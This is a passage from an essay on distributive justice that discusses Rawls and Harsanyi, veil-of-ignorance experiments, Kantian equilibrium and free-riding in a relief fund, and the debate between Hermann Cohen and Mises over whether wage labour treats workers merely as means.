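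One of these reasons is what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties must choose principles that they could willingly support whatever place they turn out to have, and Rawls thinks few people could willingly accept worse prospects so that others who already have more can gain. Utilitarians reply that education could teach people to accept sacrifices for the general welfare, as religions have for centuries. A person left with £2,000 would have good reason to reject that answer. It is harder to tell who would have the stronger complaint in the choice between the floor and the third system. The third system raises the poorest class by 4 but lowers the other four by 1, 5, 9 and 18, and the class that loses 1 is the second poorest.

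Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about what else the veil should hide. In Harsanyi's version, the chooser doesn't know who she is but knows what everyone in her society wants. If many people want their neighbours to be of one race, this preference counts in the total. Rawls hides such preferences because unjust institutions may have produced them. His version therefore avoids the problem Warnock faced when she appealed to public feeling.

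Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules both depend only on positions. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that neither approach is sensitive to whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Suppose a cleaner is in the poorest class under the third system, with £14,000, but would have had £19,000 under the floor because different jobs would pay well there. The table would show only that the lowest income had risen from £10,000 to £14,000. It would be strange to tell her that the third system is justified to her because it does the most for the poorest class. Otsuka defends the difference principle with a more personal idea of reciprocity, which takes such comparisons into account.

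### What people choose in experiments

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the choice with real money in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They put people, mostly students, into small groups and taught them four principles for distributing income: maximize the average, maximize the minimum, maximize the average with a guaranteed floor, or maximize the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Each group had to discuss the principles and agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each person to an income class and paid them accordingly.

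About three quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a floor, and hardly any chose the highest minimum. Each group that wanted a floor also had to decide how high to set it. In the example above, any floor between £2,001 and £10,000 would lead to the second system, while a floor of £12,000 would lead to the third.

These results suggest that people who don't know their place care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes, but won't give up everything else for the people at the bottom. They do not show that Rawls's parties would choose a floor. The students risked only a disappointing payment at the end of a session, while Rawls's argument depends on outcomes that are intolerable and permanent. The students also knew their own values and how they felt about risk.

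Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, report seven experiments with 6,261 participants, using a basic two-stage design. In one experiment, participants imagined a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless somebody pushed a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. They first said what they would want, purely for their own sake, if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. Pushing gave them a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. They then judged whether pushing was morally acceptable in the ordinary version of the case. They were more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that judged only the ordinary version.

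The researchers found the same shift towards the greater good in a medical dilemma, a dilemma about self-driving cars and a real choice between charities. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), $200 in the charity experiment could cure either two people of blindness in India or one in America. Participants in the veil group imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American, and more of them then gave to the Indian charity.

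Thinking about probabilities might have caused the shift even without the veil, so the researchers tested this in one of the self-driving car experiments, which had 735 participants. A car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. The veil group imagined a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. The control group imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger, so their odds were not equal. The veil group gave more support to saving the pedestrians, which is good evidence that impartiality made the difference.

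The veil can also counter self-interest. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, imagining an equal chance of being either patient increased support for saving the younger one. Older participants, who otherwise opposed this, favoured it after the exercise.

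Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022) argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics. But the findings give little support to Harsanyi against Rawls. The experimenters told participants to assume equal chances, an assumption Rawls rejects. Maximin also ranks the options equally in most of the dilemmas, since somebody dies or stays blind whichever is chosen. In the ventilator case, maximin would itself favour the younger patient, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. A test of the dispute would need a choice between an option that is better for the worst-off and one that is better on average.

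*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* comes closer to such a test. In five studies with 2,508 recruits, people chose whether an AI assistant should give most help to the worst-off member of a group or maximise the group's total. Those who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it. The veil can therefore move people towards Rawls's principle or the greatest total, depending on the options and what the experimenters tell them about the odds.

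This evidence does not settle what is just, because the parties in the original position are imaginary and Rawls is not predicting how real people would vote. But he says that a theory of justice should fit people's considered judgements, after they have adjusted the theory and the judgements in light of each other. If most people still preferred a floor after careful reflection, that would count against the difference principle, but an answer given in a short experiment is only weak evidence of what people would prefer after such reflection.

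### Whether the procedure is Kantian

In section 40 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes the original position as "a procedural interpretation of Kant's conception of autonomy and the categorical imperative". For Kant, people are autonomous when they act on a law their own reason gives them. They are heteronomous when something else determines their principles, such as their desires or their social position. Rawls argues that the veil of ignorance removes the knowledge people would need to choose heteronomous principles. For example, a landowner can't choose a principle to benefit himself as a landowner if he doesn't know that he is one.

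Rawls also calls his two principles categorical imperatives, because they apply to people whatever their particular aims. His argument for them assumes only that the parties want primary goods, which he thinks are rational to want whatever else a person wants. He puts little weight on Kant's idea of universal law. He remarks that the idea of general and universal moral principles was not new in Kant's time, and that a moral theory with no other basis would be trivial. He thinks Kant's more important idea is that free and equal people would choose moral principles for themselves.

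The philosopher Oliver Johnson objected in 1974 that the parties are trying to advance their own interests, which is what Kant meant by heteronomy. Hiding those interests from the parties doesn't make them act from duty, because their motive is still self-interest.

The best reply is that the parties' motives are only one part of the procedure. By accepting the veil, a real person who uses the original position to judge a tax shows that she already thinks she should not favour herself. According to *Kantian interpretation* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), section 40 mainly concerns how to justify the constraints on the parties, and only secondarily the principles they choose. If anyone is autonomous, it is the citizen who lives by the principles because free and equal people would choose them. Rawls even considers the parties' lack of concern for one another Kantian, because it leaves people free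 to decide on their own ends. He argues that if the parties were all altruists, their principles would bind only people willing to live as altruists.

This answers Johnson but leaves open why anyone should accept the constraints. Rawls answers that they express conditions of fairness that people already accept, or could come to accept after reflection. Kant wanted a law that binds every rational being, including one who has never thought of people as free and equal citizens. Rawls's list of primary goods also depends on facts about human life. Reath (2015), in *The "Kantian roots" of the original position*, quotes a version of the claim in section 40 in which Rawls adds "within the framework of an empirical theory". This is a large concession, since Kant denied that morality could have an empirical basis. Chaly (2015) goes further and argues that Rawls dramatically alters Kant's basic notions,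 including autonomy, freedom and rationality.

Kis argues that the primary goods are not neutral between different ways of life, and he thinks this is a problem for the whole procedure. Without neutral goods, the parties would be choosing on behalf of some people against others. Rawls's reply that the monk can refuse the extra income doesn't fully meet this objection. Someone who values a quiet communal life may lose by living in a society organised to raise incomes, even if she gives all her money away. The objection matters less for poor relief than for most policies, because almost every way of life requires food and shelter.

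Rawls later relied less on Kant. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wanted to justify his principles to citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy, so he could no longer ask them to accept Kant's moral theory. Forst, in an essay also called *Political Liberalism*, argues that the later theory is still Kantian because its validity depends on practical reason alone, not on any wider doctrine. Reath likewise sees a lasting structural similarity, since Kant and Rawls both justify principles by a procedure that starts from a conception of the person.

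Guyer derives something like Rawls's two principles more directly from Kant, without self-interested choosers or a veil of ignorance. The equal right to freedom that Kant thinks people have from birth supports equal basic liberties. Guyer's case for poor relief is that nobody could rationally consent to a system of property that left them worse off, so the system must benefit everyone.

Guyer's argument supports Rawls's earlier wording better than his final one. A person could rationally refuse a property system that left her unable to support herself, but it does not follow that she could refuse every system except the one that gives the poorest class the most. In the income example, the argument counts against abolishing relief but allows both the floor and the third system. A legislator who wants to stay close to Kant can therefore justify a guaranteed minimum with some confidence, but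 needs Rawls's further arguments to justify the difference principle.

### The bill to end poor relief

The parties in the original position would reject the repeal, since any of them might turn out to be destitute. Rawls later added a principle that society must meet citizens' basic needs so that they can understand and use their rights, and he ranked it above even the basic liberties. On the figures above, Harsanyi's chooser would also reject the repeal if utility follows the logarithm of income, but she would accept it if an extra pound were worth the same to rich and poor.

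## How many people will comply, and what follows if they do not

The parties in Rawls's original position assume that everyone will follow the principles they choose, and a person who applies Kant's universal law formula imagines a law that nobody breaks. In practice people evade taxes and ignore appeals for donations. A principle that would work well if everyone followed it may achieve nothing, or do harm, when only a few do.

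### Real and imaginary legislation

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Nonlegislative Justification* that it is a mistake to choose moral principles as if one were making law. Rule consequentialists do this, and so does T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought that such philosophers' theories converge, but Murphy believes that even if they do, their shared approach is wrong.

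A legislature can enact a rule for the good effects it would have if people obeyed it, because penalties and respect for the law will lead most people to obey. Someone who thinks of a good moral rule has no reason to expect that most people will obey it. Murphy imagines a person who devises the best possible zoning code for New York, which is stricter than the real one. This person would be mad to tell her neighbours that their legal building work is immoral because her code would forbid it.

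He makes the same point about a principle that would let people take a kidney by force to save a life. If everyone accepted it, we would all live in fear, and a legislature considering it as a bill should count that fear against it. But hardly anyone accepts the principle, so the fear does not exist, and taking one person's kidney today must be wrong because of what is done to that person.

Parents who ask "What if everyone did that?" seem to be making the mistake that Murphy describes. Singer built his generalisation argument on their question. Murphy replies that it generally has force only where most people do not do the thing being criticised. A child who throws paper from a car onto a clean street takes unfair advantage of everyone who kept the street clean, but would take advantage of nobody if everyone already littered.

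Rule consequentialists know that people break rules, so Hooker assesses codes assuming that about 90 per cent of people accept them, which leaves room for rules about dealing with the rest. But a code designed for 90 per cent acceptance may require pointless or harmful acts when only 60 per cent accept it. A separate rule for each level of acceptance would not solve the problem, because the effects also depend on whether those who reject the code are psychopaths or Kantians. Murphy's main objection is that the effects of an imaginary level of acceptance are irrelevant to how anyone should act in the actual world.

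This is a serious problem for the popular question of what society one would want to live in. It is less serious for Kant, because his imagined world is not a prediction. The borrower in his example, like the litterer, takes advantage of people who really do comply. Murphy separately objects to Kant that it is hopeless to derive morality from the conditions of rational agency alone.

Murphy exempts theories of justice and of what the law should be. Rawls wrote his principles for people who draft constitutions and statutes and can expect the courts to enforce them. The question "What if everyone did that?" therefore suits a bill better than one person's conduct. But people obey some laws much more reliably than others, and a law that works only if nobody breaks it is a bad law, so a legislator still has to estimate how many people will comply.

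### A relief fund with ten members

Suppose ten people hold 10 units each, and any of them might lose everything. They set up a voluntary relief fund. Each unit given is worth 0.3 to each of the ten, including the giver, because the fund makes them all safer and a unit matters far more to someone who has nothing. Giving up 1 unit therefore produces total benefits of 3. If some people give everything and the rest give nothing, the results are as follows.

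| Number who give everything | Each giver ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 12 | 22 |
| 9 | 27 | 37 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

Whatever the others do, each person does best by giving nothing. She gets back only 0.3 of each unit she gives, so keeping her 10 units leaves her 7 better off than giving them all. If all ten people reason like this, they end with 10 each instead of the 30 each they would have had if everyone had given everything. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

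If only three people give, each ends with 9, less than she would have had without the fund, while the other seven each have 19. With four or more givers, each giver does better than she would have without the fund, but any free riders still end up 10 ahead of her. Someone who gives because she would want everyone to give may thus be subsidising people who are now richer than she is. It is also hard to say when she has given enough because, as Murphy observes, where few people help, there is no limit to the number of desperate people one willing person could help.

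A compulsory tax of 10 leaves all ten people with 30. They would still gain if collecting the tax used up half the money. Evading it saves a person 7, so an even chance of a fine of 15 would make paying the better choice. A person can refuse to give to the voluntary fund and still vote for the tax without being a hypocrite, because the tax binds the other nine as well, but she would be a hypocrite if she voted for it and then evaded it.

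The case for the tax is this strong because all ten benefit equally. Suppose one of them is a surgeon in little danger of poverty, to whom each unit in the fund is worth only 0.05. If everyone pays, she ends with 5, half of what she started with. The tax no longer benefits everyone, and anyone who wants her to pay needs an argument about justice.

### Kantian equilibrium

Some economists have described people who would fill the fund voluntarily. In *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics*, Laffont (1975) introduced what he called Kantian economics, in which a person chooses as though everyone else would act as she does, and so must consider how the whole economy would change if they did.

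In a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for self-interested people, nobody could do better by changing only her own action. The economist John Roemer developed an alternative, Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody would prefer that everyone change their action in the same way. Roemer's cooperators have ordinary preferences and need not be altruists, but they consider changes that everyone makes together.

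The simple version applies to people who are all alike. *A game-theoretic analysis of childhood vaccination behavior* (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2021) explains that each person asks what single action she would like everyone to take, and they all reach the same answer. If every member of the relief fund gives g, each ends with 10 − g + 3g, or 10 + 2g, so all ten want everyone to give 10.

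People who differ usually won't agree on one action for everyone, so Roemer also defines a multiplicative version. Each person considers multiplying everybody's contribution, including her own, by the same factor, so that everyone gives, for example, 10 per cent more or half as much. If nobody prefers any other factor to 1, the contributions form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In symbols, if a is the list of contributions and Vⱼ(a) is person j's payoff, then Vⱼ(a) ≥ Vⱼ(λa) for every person j and every factor λ. If a factor would require someone to give more than she has, she counts as giving everything.

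When everyone gives something and each person gains if others give more, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for someone without being worse for someone else. To see why, suppose some alternative were better for someone and worse for no one, and consider the person whose contribution would rise by the largest factor, say 2. If everyone doubled their contributions instead, she would give the same as under the alternative and the others would give at least as much, so she would like doubling at least as much as the alternative. But in equilibrium she does not prefer doubling to leaving things as they are. The alternative must therefore be worse for her than the equilibrium, unless it doubles everyone's contribution, which nobody prefers to the equilibrium.

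The result fails if some people give nothing. A fund to which nobody contributes is also a Kantian equilibrium, because any multiple of zero is zero. A fund in which four people give everything and six give nothing is an equilibrium too. The four have 12 each and would lose if everyone scaled down, and no factor can raise the other six's contributions above zero. A fund with only three givers is not an equilibrium, because each giver has 9 and would rather nobody gave anything. People who follow Roemer's rule will therefore not keep up a fund that leaves them worse off than having none, but others can still free-ride on them.

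Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe people who are only partly Kantian. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) uses a version in which a person puts weight 1 − κ on her payoff given what others actually do, and weight κ on the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. Giving a unit to the relief fund lowers the first payoff by 0.7 and raises the second by 2, so she gives if 2κ is more than 0.7(1 − κ), which requires κ to be above about 0.26. A person above that threshold would give everything, even if she were the only giver and ended with 3 while the others had 13.

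The economists Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, suggest a way to avoid such exploitation. Suppose each unit that either of two people gives is worth 1 to both of them, and giving x costs the giver x²/2. Two self-interested people give 1 each and end with 1.5, while two Kantians give 2 each and end with 2. If a Kantian meets a self-interested person, she gives about 1.6 and ends with 1.3, and the other person ends with 2.1. But she could apply the factor only to what people give above the self-interested level. The other person gives nothing above that level, and multiplying zero leaves zero, so she also gives 1 and both end with 1.5. This makes it safer to be a Kantian, but the destitute get only what self-interested people would have given anyway.

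These models have only a loose connection to Kant's own test, since Roemer's cooperator asks which change for everyone would suit her best.

### Whether people reason this way

Even if universalising would be efficient, people may not do it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. This wording avoids the problem of the dentist, since most people who feel free to become dentists do not want to.

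In one study, participants considered a story about 20 people on holiday who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Two people could use it without harm, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his using it would do no harm. In the first version of the story, the others have no interest in the hook. In the second, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. Among 608 participants, 76 per cent thought it was acceptable for John to use the hook in the first version, and 44 per cent in the second.

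Participants might have taken the other fishermen's restraint as a sign that there was a rule against the hook. In a second experiment, with 250 participants, the other fishermen therefore avoided the hook in both versions out of loyalty to traditional methods. Ninety-three per cent accepted John's use of the hook when no number of users could harm the fish, compared with 51 per cent when more than five users would have wiped out the fish. This is good evidence that some people considered what would happen if everyone interested in the hook used it.

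They were not applying Korsgaard's version of Kant's test, however. In another experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. His business does not depend on the fish, so his plan would succeed even if everyone copied him. Yet acceptance of his using the oil fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen wanted to use it too. Participants seem to have cared about everyone who used the lake, as a rule consequentialist would.

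Most people did not reason this way. In an experiment that varied the number of fishermen interested in the hook, 55 per cent of participants always accepted John's using it and 18 per cent never did. Only the other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly when enough fishermen were interested that the fish would be harmed if they all used it. The researchers excluded half of the 700 people recruited for this experiment for failing questions about the story. Of 180 children aged 4 to 11 who judged two similar stories, 26 gave the predicted pair of answers and 11 gave the opposite pair.

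*Contractualist Moral Cognition* treats universalising as a way of working out what everyone could agree to. But as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, participants may simply have added up the benefits and harms. We can also learn little about relief funds from the experiments, because they concern acts that make no difference unless many people do them, while every unit given to a relief fund helps.

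In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, including Roemer, (2024) studied parents' real choices about whether to vaccinate a child against measles. Vaccinating one child also protects others, so a self-interested parent has less reason to do it when most children are already vaccinated. The researchers surveyed between 1,052 and 1,210 adults aged 20 to 45 in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Mexico. They asked how likely and how serious people thought the vaccine's side effects were, how dangerous they thought measles was, and whether parents had vaccinated their child.

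The researchers used the answers to calculate how likely each parent would be to vaccinate if all parents were self-interested, and how likely if all followed Roemer's multiplicative rule (the Kantian model). They then estimated how often parents would have to act against each model's prediction to account for their actual choices. The estimated rate was lower for the Kantian model in all six countries, and the difference was significant at the 99.9 per cent level.

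A second survey asked people in the United States and France how they would react if enough children were already vaccinated to stop a disease spreading. About 68 per cent of Americans and 58 per cent of French respondents said this would encourage them to vaccinate their own child. Only 6 and 7 per cent respectively said it would discourage them, the response expected of a free rider.

This is strong evidence against the purely self-interested model but much weaker evidence for Roemer's. The Kantian model always predicts more vaccination than the self-interested one, so anything else that leads parents to vaccinate would also appear to support it. Parents may trust their doctor, take other parents' choices as a sign that the vaccine is safe, or act out of altruism. De Donder and colleagues describe an earlier study of flu vaccination, which predicted 27 per cent coverage if people were selfish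 and 34 per cent given the altruism it measured; the best level for society would have been 46 per cent. They accept that other models might fit their own data better, including one in which only some parents are Kantians.

### Honest taxpayers and self-interested rulers

A government needs less enforcement when taxpayers consider what would happen if everyone cheated. Muñoz-Sobrado models this for a country with weak institutions. Citizens decide how much income to declare, and a self-interested elite sets the tax and decides whether to spend the revenue on public goods or keep most of it.

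In the model, the most revenue the state can raise from an income of 1 is c/(4(1 − κφ)), where c is the strength of enforcement, κ is the weight citizens put on universalising, and φ is what each unit of revenue is worth to them. Suppose c is 1 and spending on public goods is worth 1.5 per unit. The state can raise at most 0.25 from self-interested citizens (κ = 0) and about 0.36 from citizens with a κ of 0.2. If the elite keeps the money and citizens get back only 0.23 per unit, the state can raise only about 0.26 from citizens with a κ of 0.2. Even a selfish elite may therefore prefer to provide public goods, because people will then pay more tax.

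At the tax rate that raises the most revenue, self-interested citizens and those with a κ of 0.2 declare the same share of their income, which is half. That rate is 50 per cent for the self-interested and 71 per cent for those with a κ of 0.2, so the elite can also take more from a conscientious population. When citizens' morality changes the elite's decision, the public goods are worth less to citizens than the money they cost. Citizens are better off than if the elite had kept the revenue, but lower taxes might suit them better still. Muñoz-Sobrado mentions the Nordic countries and Botswana as illustrations, but the paper is theoretical and does not test its model on their tax records.

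### Cooperation between rich and poor

Even if everyone followed Roemer's rule and the result was efficient, it could still be unfair. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, consider two people who differ only in wealth. Suppose the poorer person has 10 and the richer has 20. Each cares about the size of a shared fund and how much she keeps for herself, and ranks outcomes by the product of the two amounts.

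| How they decide | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Fund | Poorer's score | Richer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own interest | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both scale what they give | 5 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 150 |
| Both scale what they keep, and keep equal amounts | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| The richer hands over 4, then both scale what they give | 7 | 8 | 15 | 105 | 120 |

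If both scale their contributions, each gives half of what she has, as under a flat tax of 50 per cent. The fund grows by half, and the poorer person pays for the whole increase. She gains from this kind of cooperation only if the richer person has less than 1.25 times as much as she does. Here the richer person has twice as much, so the poorer has a good reason to refuse, and it would be unfair to call her a free rider.

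They could instead scale what they keep. Both gain if they keep 7.5 each, but the richer person would gain more by scaling contributions. Each can sincerely say that she wants everyone to do the same thing. Scaling what they keep also allows many other divisions, such as 1 for the poorer person and 14 for the richer. Redistributing some wealth first can make cooperation worthwhile for both, as the last row of the table shows.

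The same difficulty arises when people differ in other ways. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) describes two countries that reduce pollution, one at lower cost than the other. If they scale the amount of pollution they cut, the country with lower costs gets a payoff of 2.19 and the other gets 1.83. If they scale their spending, each gets 2.03. Itai Sher had objected that Roemer's theory therefore needs a moral reason for measuring actions one way rather than another. Roemer accepts that the measure matters, but he regards finding the relevant symmetry as part of cooperation. This concedes most of Sher's point, because people need some idea of fairness before they can decide what counts as doing the same.

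Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes can be a Kantian equilibrium if the rules set suitable minimum contributions and people scale only what they give above them. In the example with 10 and 20, requiring the richer person to give at least 10, with no minimum for the poorer, can leave both with 7.5. Requiring the poorer person to give at least 8.6, with no minimum for the richer, can leave the poorer with 1 and the richer with 14. Both outcomes are efficient, and in both neither person would want to scale everyone's extra contribution by a common factor, so a legislator has to appeal to justice to reject the second. Agreeing that everyone should contribute therefore does not settle whether a relief tax should be flat or progressive.

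### The bill to end poor relief

The repeal would replace a compulsory fund with a voluntary one. Among people who face a similar risk of destitution, the voluntary fund would probably run short of money and let those who gave nothing benefit from others' contributions, so this step counts against the repeal. Some people would give because they would want everyone to, but a legislator could not count on enough people doing so. This argument gives taxpayers who are unlikely to need relief, and who would gain from the repeal, no reason to keep paying.

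## When the verdict depends on how an economy works: the dispute over wage labour

How much people would give to a voluntary relief fund is a question of fact that moral principles alone cannot answer. Kantian verdicts on larger institutions can depend on many more such questions. The German philosopher Hermann Cohen (1842–1918) argued that capitalism treats workers merely as means, and that the categorical imperative therefore points to socialism. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) replied that this argument rested on bad economics. Decades later, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the most basic principles of justice cannot depend on facts at all.

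### Why Hermann Cohen objected to wage labour

Hermann Cohen, who led a revival of Kant's philosophy at the University of Marburg, called Kant "the true and real originator of German socialism", even though Kant defended private property and thought day labourers should have no vote.

Hermann Cohen's argument relies on the humanity formula and Kant's distinction between price and dignity. A thing has a price if something of equal worth can replace it, but people have dignity, which has no equivalent. Widmer's *Hermann Cohen's Neo-Kantian Ethical Socialism* (2024) quotes Cohen's complaint that as long as others regard us merely as "labour values", they use and consume us as means. For example, a mill owner buys an hour of weaving at the market price, just as he buys coal, and records both as costs.

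He thought the law made this worse by confusing people with things. He argued that capitalist law turns the worker into the employer's property for a time, and capital into a kind of person (Widmer 2024, *Left-Kantianism in the Marburg School*). A foundation, for example, is a sum of money with legal rights of its own. He also objected to a division of labour that reduces a worker's day to one isolated action.

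Kant, however, wrote in the *Groundwork* that skill and diligence in work have a market price. A weaver can therefore sell an hour's weaving without putting a price on herself. Hermann Cohen has to show that the buyer gains control of the person as well as the work. This is plausible if she works 14 hours a day in a town with only one mill. It is much less plausible for a plumber with many customers, because he can more easily refuse a job and each customer controls much less of his life.

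### From humanity to universal law

On Widmer's account, Hermann Cohen needed the humanity formula because consistency alone permits too much. Everyone could consistently follow a rule of lying whenever it is useful, provided nobody also accepted a rule against lying. General rules must therefore treat every person as an end, as well as allow people's purposes to fit together.

He connected the two ideas by describing each person as an author of the moral law. People are ends in themselves because they belong to what Kant calls a realm of ends, a community whose members make the laws that bind them all. This suggests that if someone has to live by an institution's rules but has no part in making them, that is a sign the institution treats him merely as a means.

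Hermann Cohen therefore tested the rules of a society rather than individual maxims. A mill owner may treat her weavers kindly, but the law still lets her dismiss them all. Cohen took the same approach to Kant's claim that nobody may lie, even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. He argued that the rule to judge is one of preventing murder, which a free community could adopt without contradiction.

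He also gave up Kant's separate principle for law because he thought it would lead to "sanctifying the existing legal and state order". This seems unfair to Kant, whose general will test condemns a hereditary nobility. That principle also explains why the state may enforce some duties and not others. Without it, someone who merges law with ethics needs another explanation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hermann Cohen*, Cohen thought the laws of an ideal state would reconcile the wills of individuals and of the groups they belong to. He demanded votes for everyone because he thought an undemocratic state could control people's behaviour but not reconcile their wills. At the time, German women could not vote, and poorer men in some regions could vote only in national elections. He also held that an ideal state would allow democratic workers' collectives to own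 the means of production.

He expected progress from legislation and trade unions and opposed revolution. Orthodox Marxists dismissed his kind of ethics as a reflection of existing social relations, and some thought unions were futile. He valued unions because they let workers deliberate together and act as a single legal person, and so behave as people who set their own ends.

### Two readings of his socialism

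On what Widmer calls the "purposive labour reading", Hermann Cohen mainly wanted to reorganise work so that it respects workers' humanity. James Furner, who supports this reading, focuses on a passage about the division of labour. He takes Cohen to mean that menial machine work is incompatible with treating people as ends, and that everyone therefore has a strict duty to condemn capitalism. For example, a man who feeds sheets of metal into a press all day has little chance to use his capacity to set ends.

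Harry van der Linden puts more weight on democracy. He reads Hermann Cohen as wanting everyone to be among the "co-legislators of the institutions in which we function", including the firms where they work. *Cohen, Collective Responsibility, and Economic Democracy* (1991) applies these ideas to the modern business corporation. On van der Linden's reading, giving the man at the press more varied tasks would not be enough, because the man would still have no vote on how the firm is run.

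Widmer thinks these interpretations are too narrow, though not wrong. She argues that for Hermann Cohen the humanity formula is a guide to interpreting social practices and does not produce a specific duty by itself. It lets people see a labour contract or a law of inheritance as something that humans chose and could change. Cohen's remarks on labour were an example of this method, which he meant to replace historical materialism, the Marxist theory that economic conditions determine a society's law and morality.

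Widmer's reading explains why he discussed inheritance and foundations alongside factory work, which a theory of good work would hardly require. Its weakness is that he wrote little about what he meant by treating humanity as a "functional" concept, so she explains it partly through the work of his student Ernst Cassirer. Her reading also makes his argument less useful to a legislator, since a method of interpretation does not determine which laws to pass.

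Furner bases his case for socialism on a conflict within capitalism's basic structure, not on the humanity formula. In *Can Kant's Formula of the End in Itself Condemn Capitalism?* (2019), he examines whether any existing argument from the formula establishes a strict duty to condemn capitalism. In *Rescuing autonomy from Kant* (2023), he argues that Kant's formulas presuppose a belief in God that Kant cannot justify, and he appeals instead to the conflict within capitalism to defend autonomy, and with it socialism.

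### Mises's reply

Mises answered Hermann Cohen in a section of *Socialism* (1922) called *The Categorical Imperative as a Foundation for Socialism*. He thought ethics was the weakest part of Kant's system, but his main objection doesn't depend on that. The argument for socialism, he wrote, "stands or falls" with the claim that private ownership of the means of production makes some or all people means rather than ends. He thought Hermann Cohen had taken this claim from Marx and from popular ideas about rich and poor, without answering the liberal economists who denied it.

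In Mises's account of the market, each person sees others primarily as means to his own purposes, and is a means to theirs. A baker uses the miller to get flour, and the miller uses the baker to get paid. Since nobody can prosper without serving others, he argues, the contrast between means and ends disappears. He compares society to a living body, borrowing Kant's description of an organism as something "in which everything is end and reciprocally also means".

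The reply answers anyone who thinks that using other people is wrong in itself. But reciprocity alone does not satisfy the humanity formula. Two swindlers who sell each other fake watches use each other, and each treats the other merely as a means. The comparison with a body has a similar problem, because a liver serves the heart and depends on it but has no purposes of its own for others to respect.

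*Mises, Kant, and Worker Exploitation*, a commentary from the Mises Institute, which promotes Mises's economics, admits that Hermann Cohen would probably not have accepted the argument from reciprocity, and offers a better one. Coal can be burned without its consent, but a labour contract takes effect only if the worker consents, and the employer may do to her only what she has agreed to. Making a contract with someone therefore means recognising her as an independent person.

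This is close to Kant's own reasoning about the false promise, where the lender cannot share the borrower's purpose. An honest employer hides nothing, and a worker can willingly share the purpose of making cloth for pay. But whether her agreement shows that the employer respects her as a person depends on what would have happened if she had refused. A worker who would otherwise go hungry may sign a contract that gives her employer power over most of her waking life.

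Mises also argued that it makes no sense to ask whether someone is an end or a means for society as a whole, because only people and associations have purposes. He called treating society as if it had a will "animistic thought". He is right that society does not use anyone, but legislators have purposes, and Hermann Cohen was criticising laws that they could amend.

In *Austrian Constructivism*, Millgram adapts the Austrian economists' case against central planning into an argument for something like the humanity formula. Their ideas therefore need not count against Kant, and the dispute between Hermann Cohen and Mises is not simply one between Kantian ethics and markets.

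### Moral premises and economic ones

Neither man set out his argument in numbered steps, but separating the premises shows where they disagree. A fair version of Hermann Cohen's argument follows.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The law must not let anyone treat a person merely as a means. | Moral |
| An employer treats workers merely as means if he directs their work for his own ends and they have no acceptable alternative. | Moral |
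| Where private owners hold the means of production, most workers have no acceptable alternative. | Economic and historical |
| Workers would escape this treatment if they owned their firms together, and no smaller reform would be enough. | Economic |

If all four premises are true, the law should move towards worker ownership. The condition that workers have no acceptable alternative is an addition to his argument. Without it, the second premise would also condemn the plumber's customer.

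Mises's reply has a similar structure.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People do not treat one another merely as means if each also serves the other's ends. | Moral |
| In a market with private property, everyone serves other people's ends and other people serve theirs. | Economic |
| This exchange gives everyone a better existence. | Economic and historical |

Mises concludes that private ownership does not make anyone merely a means. He and Hermann Cohen disagree about a moral premise as well as economic ones, since Hermann Cohen would deny that mutual service is enough. But even if Mises accepted both of Hermann Cohen's moral premises, he could still reject socialism, because he thinks the economic premises are false. A reader who rejects Mises's account of respect could oppose socialism for the same reason.

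Some premises that look purely economic also depend on a moral choice. When Mises claims that the market gives everyone a better existence, he is mainly comparing it with people working in isolation. Almost any society would pass that test, since even a badly treated servant may eat better than a hermit. A socialist would compare the market with the best alternative system. Which comparison is right is a moral question that data cannot settle.

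### What evidence would decide the economic premises

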